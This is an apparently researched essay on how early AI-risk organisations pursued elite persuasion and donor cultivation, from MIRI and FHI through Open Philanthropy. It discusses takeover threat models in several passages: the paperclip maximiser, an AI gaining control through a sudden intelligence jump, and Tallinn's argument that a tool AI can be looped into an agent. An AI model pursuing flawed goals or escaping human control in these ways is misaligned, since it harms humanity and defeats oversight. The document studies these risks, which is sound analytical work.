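# Persuading the Few: Elite Outreach and Donor Cultivation in Early Work on AI Risk

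## What was the strategy, and who pursued it?

Between 2000 and the end of 2022, a small set of organisations tried to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence mainly by persuading influential people that the danger was real. They concentrated on researchers in machine learning (the branch of computer science behind modern AI), the leaders of AI laboratories, wealthy donors and government officials. They put far less effort into the press, voters or protest. Trying to change what a few influential people believe and do, instead of changing mass opinion, is called elite persuasion. Activists distinguish between an "inside game", which relies on access to decision-makers, and an "outside game", which relies on public pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written when some campaigners had turned to marches and hunger strikes, clearly places the earlier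 movement in the inside game.

### The danger and the plan for averting it

AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Most of the people concerned expected the risk to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 web page by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes the dangers at issue. Governments or other groups might use powerful systems as weapons or tools of social control, or someone might build a very capable agent whose goals did not match human interests. The page repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that manages a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the universe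 into paperclips. The harm comes from the AI's great competence in pursuing the flawed goal its makers gave it, and does not require the AI to misunderstand what they wanted. Open Philanthropy called the argument "highly speculative" but plausible enough to prepare for, and noted that the organisations then active had studied loss of control much more than misuse by states.

A theory of change is an account of the steps by which an activity is supposed to produce the result its backers want. A charity that gives away mosquito nets has a short one: the nets keep mosquitoes off sleeping children, and fewer children catch malaria. The theory of change for AI risk was longer, and nobody wrote an agreed version of it, but in outline it went like this:

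1. Donors pay for research posts, fellowships and meetings.
2. The money turns a fringe worry into a field with its own papers, problems and institutes.
3. The field gains standing among machine learning researchers, who had mostly ignored or dismissed the subject.
4. Members of the field advise, or go to work for, the laboratories that will build AGI and the governments that will regulate it.
5. When AGI comes near, the people making the decisions already understand the risk.

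The first three steps are known as field-building. The first step also called for donor cultivation, which means building a relationship with a wealthy person over time so that they come to share a concern and fund work on it. Every step could fail. For example, a researcher could accept a grant without sharing the worry behind it, and a safety specialist who joined a laboratory might mainly help it build AGI sooner.

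Some people stated parts of this reasoning openly at the time. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, one donor's guide for people deciding where to give, argued that governments consult outside experts when making technical policy, so useful policy would require a consensus among leading machine learning researchers. On that view, advocates had to persuade the researchers first, and lobbying officials too early could turn the researchers against safety rules altogether. The guide was a private individual's opinion, but it set out the order of steps more clearly than most institutional documents.

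### The organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AGI. According to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, its staff came to believe that a superintelligent machine might cause human extinction, and in 2005 the institute began working to reduce that risk instead. It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and became known for mathematical research.

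Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's long-term prospects. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, its first funding was a small part of James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to the university. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, writes in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that it spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement and that AI became a main subject only after 2010. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

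The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge University, studies threats to human survival, including AI. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set it up in 2012, according to the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director.

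The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others started in 2014, organised conferences and open letters and passed donors' money on to researchers.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became the largest funder in the field. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* notes that it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do the most good. Much of the early money and staff for AI risk came from that movement.

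The same people had roles in several of these organizations. Tallinn was a major donor to MIRI and a founder of CSER and FLI. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on science while he worked at the Chinese company Baidu, then led safety research at OpenAI, and then left to start and head a rival laboratory, Anthropic. The distinction between the field and the people it tried to persuade is therefore a little artificial.

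The main dates are these:

| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute | Campos and Schiff |
| 2005 | The Singularity Institute turns to AI risk; Bostrom founds FHI | Campos and Schiff; Sandberg |
| 2008 | FHI holds a conference on global catastrophic risks; AI is one topic among several, and Yudkowsky speaks | Sandberg |
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and a colleague start DeepMind, a company with the stated aim of building AGI | Campos and Schiff |
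| 2011 | FHI holds its first conference devoted to AI, and Hassabis presents | Sandberg |
| 2012 | Rees, Price and Tallinn found CSER | *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* |
| 2014 | Tegmark and others start FLI; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*; Sandberg |
| 2015 | FLI holds a conference in Puerto Rico; Elon Musk gives FLI $10 million; Musk, Sam Altman and others launch OpenAI | Sandberg; Campos and Schiff |
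| 2016 | Open Philanthropy begins a grant programme on AI risk | Campos and Schiff |
| 2017 | FLI holds a conference at Asilomar, California; FHI launches a programme on the governance of AI | Sandberg |
| 2020 | Toby Ord of FHI publishes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers | Sandberg |
| 2021 | FHI's governance programme leaves Oxford and becomes the independent Centre for the Governance of AI; Anthropic begins work | Sandberg; Campos and Schiff |
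| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November, and AI becomes a subject of general public interest | Campos and Schiff |

### No single plan

Campos and Schiff describe a split among these organisations that opened around 2015. The older circle around MIRI thought that making AGI safe was an extremely hard technical problem and that AI might improve very suddenly. A newer circle, whose prominent members included Amodei, the researcher Paul Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, thought the problem was more tractable and expected gradual progress, which left more room to learn along the way and to work closely with industry. As the newer circle gained influence, effort moved from academic theory towards laboratories and policymaking. Views on who the most important insiders were therefore differed from person to person and changed over time.

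They also disagreed about outreach to the public. The 2018 donor guide said that outreach to the general population probably did more harm than good. Less than a year earlier, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had published an overview of the field that noted how little focused outreach there was and suggested that someone take it on.

Some organisations had been addressing the public for years. Sandberg lists "publics" among the groups FHI tried to reach, alongside policymakers, entrepreneurs and research fields. Anyone could read Overcoming Bias, a group blog that FHI helped start in 2006, or LessWrong, the discussion forum that later grew out of it. FLI's open letters and the Asilomar principles for developing AI were also public. Several thousand AI researchers signed the principles, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020).

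### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was by far the largest piece of public work. The fullest claim for its effects is in *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, an "impact case study" that the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's 2021 national research assessment. Universities write these documents to show that their research changed something outside academia, so they have every reason to put the case strongly. Oxford reported that the book had sold over 250,000 copies, appeared in 31 languages and reached more than 7 million people online. It also claimed that the book had influenced public understanding, government policy, company policy and philanthropy.

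Some of these claims are better supported than others. The figure of 7 million seems to combine 4.8 million views of Bostrom's TED talk on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some people may have watched more than once, and watching the talk doesn't mean having read the book. As evidence that public opinion changed, the case study cites "dozens of people" who wrote that the book had altered their thinking, but no survey.

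On policy, Oxford points to recommendations by parliamentary committees that had heard from FHI staff. For example, a House of Commons committee called for a standing commission on AI, and a House of Lords committee asked for more doctoral places in machine learning. These were only recommendations, and the extra doctoral places would have increased the number of AI researchers whether or not any of them cared about safety.

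The evidence about donors is better. Open Philanthropy's chief executive had publicly named *Superintelligence* as one of the reasons he came to take AI risk seriously, and one of its programme officers told Oxford that Bostrom's work had directly informed its decisions. Open Philanthropy was by then FHI's most important funder, so it was hardly neutral, but it was in a position to know. It also had links to people concerned with AI risk before the book appeared. Staff of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which it grew, had talked to the Singularity Institute and to Tallinn in 2011, three years before publication.

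Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was sold to the public, but it was also a means of persuading an elite. His advice to readers fits this. According to *Superintelligence 29*, the last instalment of an online reading group on the book, his closing chapter recommended building a capable base of supporters who take the future seriously, with an "informed and discerning donor network" as a key example. He also recommended shaping the culture of the field while it was still young and promoting good practice among AI researchers. The summary mentions no campaign for the general reader to join.

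### Is "elite persuasion" a fair description?

CEA's overview, which also appears in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, estimated spending by organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Dedicated outreach projects received nothing in 2014 or 2015. In 2016 they received $0.17 million out of $6.56 million, or less than 3 per cent, while technical research received $4.66 million and work on strategy $1.50 million. CEA said the outreach figure was small because organisations were being cautious and avoiding messages that might frame the subject badly. Sandberg remembers similar caution at FHI, where staff often worried about too much media exposure because it took up time and sometimes set off "cascades of misunderstanding".

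These figures show that mass persuasion received a tiny share of the money. Most of the rest paid for research, so the figures do not show that it went on persuading elites. The claim that the research was partly meant to win over insiders is an inference from what people said about it. Sandberg writes that FHI members began publishing at AI conferences partly because the work interested them and partly in response to practitioners who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. According to the donor guide, progress was expected to come from persuading AI researchers through "technical outreach and publishing good work".

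Outside observers describe the movement in much the same way. Campos and Schiff call it an "elite-led project" and contrast it with the movements on climate change and animal welfare, whose founders presented their causes early on as social problems in which ordinary people had a part. If the remedy for AI risk is advanced computer science, most citizens cannot contribute to it. In a 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found a close-knit network that relied heavily on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group with outsized influence on policy.

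This description would be much weaker if records showed that FHI and MIRI staff spent a large share of their time on mass audiences. CEA classed both organisations under research but acknowledged that they did significant outreach. The description would also be much weaker if a sizeable campaign before 2023 turned out to have asked ordinary citizens to vote, march or write to their representatives. Evidence that donors or officials acted because of pressure from voters would count against it too.

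The most serious doubt is whether "elite persuasion" describes the later years. CEA forecast that outreach spending would jump to $1.10 million in 2017, about 12 per cent of the total, but it called its 2017 numbers "a very loose guess", and its series ends there. If outreach spending kept growing at anything like that pace until 2022, the term would describe the first half of the period much better than the second.

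## Why expect a handful of people to decide how AGI turns out?

Concentrating on a few researchers, executives and officials makes sense only if those people will have a large say in whether AGI is safe. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) is an early argument that a small group could determine the outcome. It was a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. When Yudkowsky announced the draft, he called it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI". Friendly AI was his name for AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it becomes more capable.

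### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to go along with them:

- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because one person or small group who refuses can wreck it. A worldwide agreement never to build AGI would be an example.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as the voters of a country or the members of a legislature. One of his examples was a law that makes AI researchers report publicly how they intend to keep their systems safe.
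- A local strategy needs only a small group with enough skill, money and determination to complete a particular task.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies impossible. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes succeeded, but only after decades of work and with some luck, since a movement can't control how willing the public is to listen. He warned that history books make such movements look more promising than they are, because they cover the ones that had an effect and omit the far larger number that had none. He found local strategies the most plausible in ordinary cases. Raising a hundred million dollars was not easy, he wrote, but it was "vastly easier" than pushing through a global political change.

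He offered no figures for this comparison, and the two are not equivalent. A global political change, such as a treaty that governments enforced, might reduce the danger directly, while a hundred million dollars would only pay for an attempt to make AI safe that could fail. The sum was also about fifteen times what the whole field spent in 2016, by CEA's estimate.

### The first-mover effect

For Yudkowsky, the choice between a majoritarian and a local strategy depended on what the first very capable AI could do. If that AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself, and if many safe AIs could protect people from a few dangerous ones, it would be enough for most developers to be careful. Researchers could copy each other's successes, the law could punish carelessness, and humanity would survive the occasional failure. Yudkowsky compared this to the world before nuclear and biological weapons,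 when a criminal could do a lot of damage but not destroy civilisation.

He expected something different, which he called the first-mover effect. This is the situation in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever AI first passes some threshold of ability. It rests on two assumptions:

1. If the first AI past the threshold is unsafe, it can wipe out humanity.
2. If the first AI past the threshold is safe, it can prevent later AIs from doing so, or find some other way to protect people.

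If both are true, somebody has to make AI safe only once, in one place, but they have to succeed on the first attempt and before any less careful project builds AGI. A small group could in principle do this, although the technical problem would be extremely hard.

The best-known threshold is self-improvement. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how to design proteins and has advanced nanotechnology about a week later. A rival project a month behind would be too late to affect the outcome.

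Yudkowsky also drew an analogy to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but humans passed the important thresholds slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology. The analogy is loose, because AI companies regularly hire each other's staff and read each other's papers, while chimpanzees had no comparable way to learn from humans.

Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate the probability of a sharp jump in intelligence, though he thought it was the most likely outcome. He also argued that technical work to prepare for a sharp jump would still be useful if AI progressed slowly, whereas a plan designed for slow progress would fail catastrophically if a jump came. He thought it should be possible to switch to making most AIs safe if there was no jump.

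This is a reasonable argument for doing technical research, but a weaker one for neglecting the public. By his own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so people who waited to see whether a jump was coming would start very late.

### Build it, or persuade the builders?

A small group that believes in the first-mover effect can either try to build the first AGI itself and make it safe, or try to persuade the people who are likely to build it. The two plans require different staff, different levels of secrecy and different allies.

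In October 2013, five people met to argue about this choice. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, often thought MIRI's strategy was bad but didn't know MIRI's reasons for it. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, came to explain them. Open Philanthropy later published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

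Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". MIRI would identify the theoretical problems, bring together people who could solve them and find the money to pay those people. He had little hope of handing the results to an unrelated AGI project thirty years later, because he thought its builders would need to design for safety from the beginning. He did not think the successful project had to be MIRI's own, but he thought its staff would need to be far more worried than anyone he saw at existing AI projects. He said that MIRI was gathering people more to do research than to influence others.

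Karnofsky thought the problem was much too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained. He wanted the subject to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people working on it independently. He thought the best path was to convince researchers in Steinhardt's field that the danger was real, and to persuade them to be careful and to work on safety.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that he could not see how everybody would learn to build a safe AGI without somebody having learned to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Muehlhauser worried that other people might use safety research to build AGI, so some of it might have to stay secret. Karnofsky replied that people had agreed before to hold back dangerous technologies until they were ready, often with governments taking control. He described no case in detail, and later in the meeting he suggested that someone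 look for historical examples, so he had not established this part of his argument.

Steinhardt described a tradeoff between technical safety work and outreach. If researchers do more technical work in advance, developers can add the results to a system later in its construction. Less technical work is necessary if developers are willing to design for safety from the start, but making them willing takes much more outreach. MIRI believed that safety had to come from the start, which by Steinhardt's reasoning made persuading the builders more important, unless MIRI could build AGI first.

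The two sides were closer than their opening statements suggest. Muehlhauser said he saw engaging academics as a large part of his job. He had also moved MIRI towards technical research, partly because academics responded better to it than to strategy work. Yudkowsky had recently lectured at MIT. Much of the remaining disagreement was about which academics mattered. MIRI had put a lot of effort into mathematical logic and the people who might work on it, while Karnofsky wanted it to spend more time with people who worked on AI.

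Anyone who wants to persuade the builders of AGI has to guess years ahead which technique will work and who will be good at it. A wrong guess can direct the effort at people who will have no influence on the outcome. In one short exchange, for example, Yudkowsky thought that neural networks, the kind of system behind modern AI, had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt correctly told him that they were "the hottest thing around".

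They also discussed politicians. Yudkowsky brought up the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to make people take the nuclear chain reaction seriously. Szilard's side won over a reluctant Enrico Fermi, then got Albert Einstein to send a letter to President Roosevelt, who paid attention. Yudkowsky doubted that this kind of elite persuasion would work again. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought the government could follow only as far as biotechnology. He found it easier to imagine well-known AI researchers winning a hundred-million-dollar project by saying that the country needed AI to fight terrorists.

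Karnofsky strongly disagreed, saying it was not very hard to win powerful backers for caution once people understood that a technology had implications for national security. Amodei added that NASA took asteroids seriously and that, as he understood it, the American defence research agency DARPA had once declined to fund some synthetic biology work because of safety concerns. Governments did take up AI safety in 2023, so Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether officials could understand the subject at all. His worry that they would be more interested in AI's power than its safety has held up better.

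### Would the world's elites manage without help?

Persuading elites is worth the effort only if they would otherwise get things wrong and if they will listen. Muehlhauser raised the first condition in 2013 when he asked whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI "just fine" without special efforts by people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

He made a hopeful argument and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. There would probably be visible warnings before AI became dangerous, because performance in areas such as vision and speech had mostly improved smoothly. Elites who saw the warnings would take precautions, as they had against asteroids, if only because a catastrophe would kill them too. The precautions would work because leaders could identify good experts by simple signs such as Nobel prizes, and because early AIs could help make later ones safe.

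Muehlhauser did not find this very comforting. Elites had often failed to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he cited the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War as examples of their failures. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10 per cent. He also noted that otherwise intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and that many past researchers who believed AI was near had not taken the dangers very seriously. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. He said the collection was not representative of any group and was not strong evidence about who was right.

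The reasons behind these opinions are still useful. The MIRI researcher Anna Salamon was fairly optimistic because nobody gains if AI kills everyone, whereas Germany would have gained if it had built the atomic bomb first and conquered the world. Christiano expected the problems of controlling AI to get harder gradually, so people would have dealt with slightly easier versions before they faced the most dangerous ones. He also expected an unreliable system to be worth less to its owner, which would give companies a commercial reason to fix it.

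The economist James Miller used a prisoner's dilemma to explain how leaders could understand the danger and still cause a disaster. In his scenario, the United States and China can each develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and going slowly makes a catastrophe less likely. If China goes slowly, the United States may prefer to go quickly, accepting some extra risk for a much better chance of being first. If China goes quickly, the United States may still prefer to go quickly, because it doesn't want China to win. China can reason the same way, so both go quickly, although both would be better off if both went slowly.

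Miller's argument is a serious problem for elite persuasion. The theory of change outlined in the previous section ends with decision-makers who already understand the risk. In Miller's example, both governments understand it, but this does not help them because they lack an agreement that each can trust the other to keep. If Miller is right, someone has to change the situation in which leaders choose as well as what they believe.

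Salamon and Miller don't really contradict each other, because everyone can lose from a catastrophe while each side still gains from running a slightly higher risk of one. The more each side expects to win by being first, the stronger the temptation. In a short reply to Miller, the economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Muehlhauser noted that Hanson gave no reasons there, but Hanson had argued at length elsewhere against the idea that the first AI would take everything.

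### Hanson's objection and the argument from computing power

Hanson taught at George Mason University and was a research associate at FHI. He debated the subject with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, and MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden jump in an AI's intelligence.

Hanson accepted that machine intelligence might make the whole economy grow far faster, but he doubted that one project could race ahead while the rest of the world stood still. In his view, useful knowledge mostly comes in many small pieces, and no single team discovers more than a small share of them. Teams also trade with each other, copy each other and build on the same tools, so a project that cut itself off to keep its discoveries secret would lose access to everybody else's. He therefore expected progress to be spread over many actors,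 just as no single company owns the knowledge behind modern industry.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to improve its own design would be a new kind of thing, and that the history of economic growth was a poor guide to it. Nobody could test this in 2008, since no such AI existed. The disagreement matters for outreach because, if Hanson was right, one laboratory's caution would make little difference, and the laws and commercial pressures on all laboratories would matter more.

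A later version of the premise relies on computing power instead of a sudden jump. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can pay for them. Ideas can spread as widely as Hanson expected, but most people who have them will still be unable to use them at full scale. So only a few people will decide how to train the most advanced AI, even if progress is as gradual as the newer circle around Christiano and Karnofsky expected.

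If computing power is what counts, advocates can also better judge whom to approach, because they can look for the companies buying the most chips. In Yudkowsky's 2008 picture, by contrast, the first AGI might come from an obscure project.

However, the argument from computing power shows only that few organisations can be at the front, not that the first to build AGI will be able to stop the others. If a second company can build an equally capable system six months later, the first company's caution protects people for only six months. Chips and training methods also improve, so twenty companies may be able to afford in a few years what only three can afford this year.

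Belief in a first-mover advantage can affect events even if it is false. RAND, the American research institute, has modelled the international race to AGI as a choice about whether to speed up, with the perceived benefit of being first weighed against the perceived risks. An advocate who tells a head of government that the first AGI will decide the future of the world makes both the benefit and the risks seem greater, so the listener may slow down or try harder to win.

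### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much the number of laboratories matters. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that N laboratories have the same chance of building AGI first. An advocate who approaches the leader of one laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of persuading them to take safety seriously. If that laboratory then gets to AGI first, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percentage points lower than it would have been. The expected reduction in risk is

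0.30 × (1 ÷ N) × 10 percentage points.

With two laboratories this comes to 1.5 points, and with ten it comes to 0.3. A leader may also agree with the advocate and then lose the argument to investors, the board or a government. If that happens half the time, the gain halves again:

| Number of laboratories | Expected cut in risk if the leader decides | Expected cut in risk if others overrule the leader half the time |
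|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 points | 0.75 points |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 0.3 points | 0.15 points |

If the catastrophe is human extinction, even a gain of 0.15 points would matter a great deal, so a larger number of laboratories does not by itself make persuasion a bad use of money. An advocate can also approach every leader. With the same chance of success each time, the total gain is 3 points for any N, but ten laboratories require five times as many relationships as two. This calculation leaves out the possibility that talking to ambitious people about AGI leads some of them to start another laboratory, which would raise N.

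The first-mover effect is built into the formula, which counts only the laboratory that gets to AGI first. If any laboratory can cause a catastrophe whenever it builds AGI, every leader has to be careful, and the local strategy becomes a unanimous one, though among a small group. If the advocate has an independent 30 per cent chance of persuading each leader, the chance of persuading both of two leaders is 9 per cent. For five leaders it is about 0.2 per cent, and for ten it is about six in a million.

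These last figures are too pessimistic, because real leaders are not independent. One convinced leader may influence the rest, and a government can impose the same rule on all of them. But the advocate then needs an agreement or a law as well as private conversations.

### How many developers were there in 2026?

By October 2026, the number of frontier laboratories, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models of their day, depended on where one drew the line. On a strict count, there were two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one score, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an older Anthropic model 53 points each in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026). Later that month, it gave Anthropic's leading model 58 points in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

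Google, Meta and xAI were also training large models, which brings the count to five. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) gives scores on the same index for three Chinese models that anyone can download. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its own model, against 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3. Adding the developers of these three models and DeepSeek, another Chinese company, brings the count to nine. In the worked example, the expected gain from persuading one leader is 1.5 points with two laboratories, 0.6 with five and about 0.3 with nine, so the possible counts for 2026 cover nearly the example's whole range of gains.

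Some laboratories were also more likely than others to build AGI first. A laboratory with a 40 per cent chance of being first would be worth 1.2 points in the example, however many weaker rivals it had. This favours concentrating on the leaders, if an advocate can tell which they are. The advocate also has to start early, because a relationship may take years to build and the ranking can change within months.

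The argument from computing power looks fairly good on this evidence. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), those four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77 per cent in a year. Very few organisations can compete at that level of spending. But the Chinese scores show that several companies could stay within 15 points of the best model, although a gap in points doesn't directly show how many months behind they are.

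No company had pulled so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered, which fits Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. This does not settle their argument, because the first-mover effect concerns a threshold that AI may not yet have reached. Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If so, several companies are approaching Yudkowsky's threshold at about the same time. A leader who slows down to be careful may let a competitor reach it first, and persuading that leader would achieve little unless the competitors slowed down too.

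## How were wealthy donors brought in?

Every step in the theory of change depended on money, and much of the early money came from a few rich people: James Martin, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk, and the couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Some read the arguments about AI risk and agreed with them, while Martin and Thiel may have been funding something broader.

### James Martin and Oxford

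Martin was an IT entrepreneur who became a futurist, wrote more than 100 books and lived on his own island in Bermuda. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) describes how part of Martin's fortune reached Bostrom. The two men had already come across each other, and Bostrom appeared in a documentary that Martin produced. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, then told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office.

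According to FHI legend, Oxford liked to seat donors next to interesting academics at dinner, and Bostrom won Martin over by talking to him about existential risk. This may be true, but the evidence is second-hand, and Martin died in 2013. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point and that he could not remember which dinner happened when.

Martin had decided to pay for research on the future before Bostrom approached the university. Bostrom therefore needed only a share of a planned gift, which is much easier to get than a stranger's support for an unfamiliar idea. His share was small, enough to fund a few people for three years. FHI made AI a main subject only later, so Martin's money helped work on AI risk mainly by creating the institute.

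### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the Singularity Institute's lead donor, according to Campos and Schiff. In 2006 he offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's donations to the institute. Little is on record about what persuaded him, and it is not clear that he agreed with the institute about AI.

Karnofsky raised this doubt in 2012, after supporters of the institute had cited Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers. He replied that he had found no public statement by either man endorsing the institute's specific views. He had heard Thiel speak at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, and thought Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky guessed that Thiel might be paying for the summit, or for ambitious technology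 in general.

Thiel's other investments fit this guess. Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Thiel became the first investor in their company, DeepMind.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the clearest case of a donor convinced by the arguments themselves. He found and read Yudkowsky's essays. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports that he then emailed Yudkowsky, writing that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". While in California for other meetings, he met Yudkowsky at a Panera Bread bakery, and they talked for four hours. Afterwards he wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000.

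The cheque was tiny for a man of Tallinn's wealth, but he soon gave his time and reputation as well. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him on stage for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), first met him eight years earlier, around the time Tallinn spoke at a Singularity Summit. By 2011 Tallinn was trying to persuade other people with money to donate. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) records a phone call and five weeks of emails in which Tallinn argued the institute's case to a sceptic.

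Tallinn admitted on the call that he did not know the institute's research well. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He put the chance that humanity would die in an AGI disaster in the double digits. He said this gave him the outlook of someone with a terminal disease, who would rather try an unproven cure than do nothing. As a lifelong programmer, he was also willing to vouch for the intelligence of the institute's staff.

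Tallinn went on to co-found CSER and FLI. *Jaan Tallinn* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence) also lists seats on a European Commission expert group and the Estonian president's academic advisory board. Fortune (2020) names FHI among the organisations he funded. Through some essays and an afternoon's conversation, Yudkowsky had gained a donor who recruited others and sat on government committees. Yudkowsky could hardly have planned this, because Tallinn approached him.

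### Elon Musk

Bostrom's ideas about superintelligent machines influenced Musk, according to Fortune, and Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence* when it came out. In January 2015 he attended FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported that shortly afterwards he decided to sponsor a $10 million programme of research grants, which FLI would run. MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year at the time, according to Open Philanthropy.

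FLI invited researchers to apply, so the money could reach people with no connection to MIRI or FHI. Musk also gave money to FHI, and Ough notes that people later used his enthusiasm for the institute against it.

### Moskovitz, Tuna and their adviser

Moskovitz and Tuna came to give far more than any of the other donors, but there is little evidence that anyone set out to convert them to AI risk. They wanted to give most of their fortune away effectively, and they worked with GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had started in 2007. In 2011 GiveWell set up a project to look beyond well-proven charities, and it became Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was therefore the person advocates had to convince.

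Karnofsky's change of mind is the best documented of any major funder's. Documents from 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2014 record his views at the time, and in 2016 he explained the change himself. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) summarizes his explanation, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives it in full.

He first heard the arguments in 2007 from people such as Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and Carl Shulman. He found them fascinating and accepted that a very powerful AI might not share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, and noticed that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them. He concluded that experts probably had good counterarguments and had not bothered to publish them. A June post on GiveWell's blog carried his view that AI posed enormous risks and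 deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell 2010).

The institute's other projects did not help. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff in February 2011, one of the first things they described was Vassar's plan to have a panel of experts make sense of research on subjects such as diet.

### The argument with Tallinn

In his exchange with Tallinn that spring, Karnofsky focused on the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. He thought an AGI could likewise calculate which action best served a goal, report the answer and stop. People could then use a very powerful system without letting it act on its own.

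Tallinn replied that a programmer could turn such a system into an agent by adding a simple loop that carried out its recommendations. He added that the owner might ask it how to improve its own code, and that competition would push owners to make their systems as powerful as possible. Karnofsky accepted that the system would be dangerous, but worried more that a person would use it to take over the world. He thought research on Friendly AI would not help with that, because a malicious owner would ignore it, and a well-intentioned owner, who let other people check what they did, would not need it.

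Amodei was also on the phone call, and he was at least as sceptical. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or that a bomb might look so different from what they expected that trying to defuse it would set it off.

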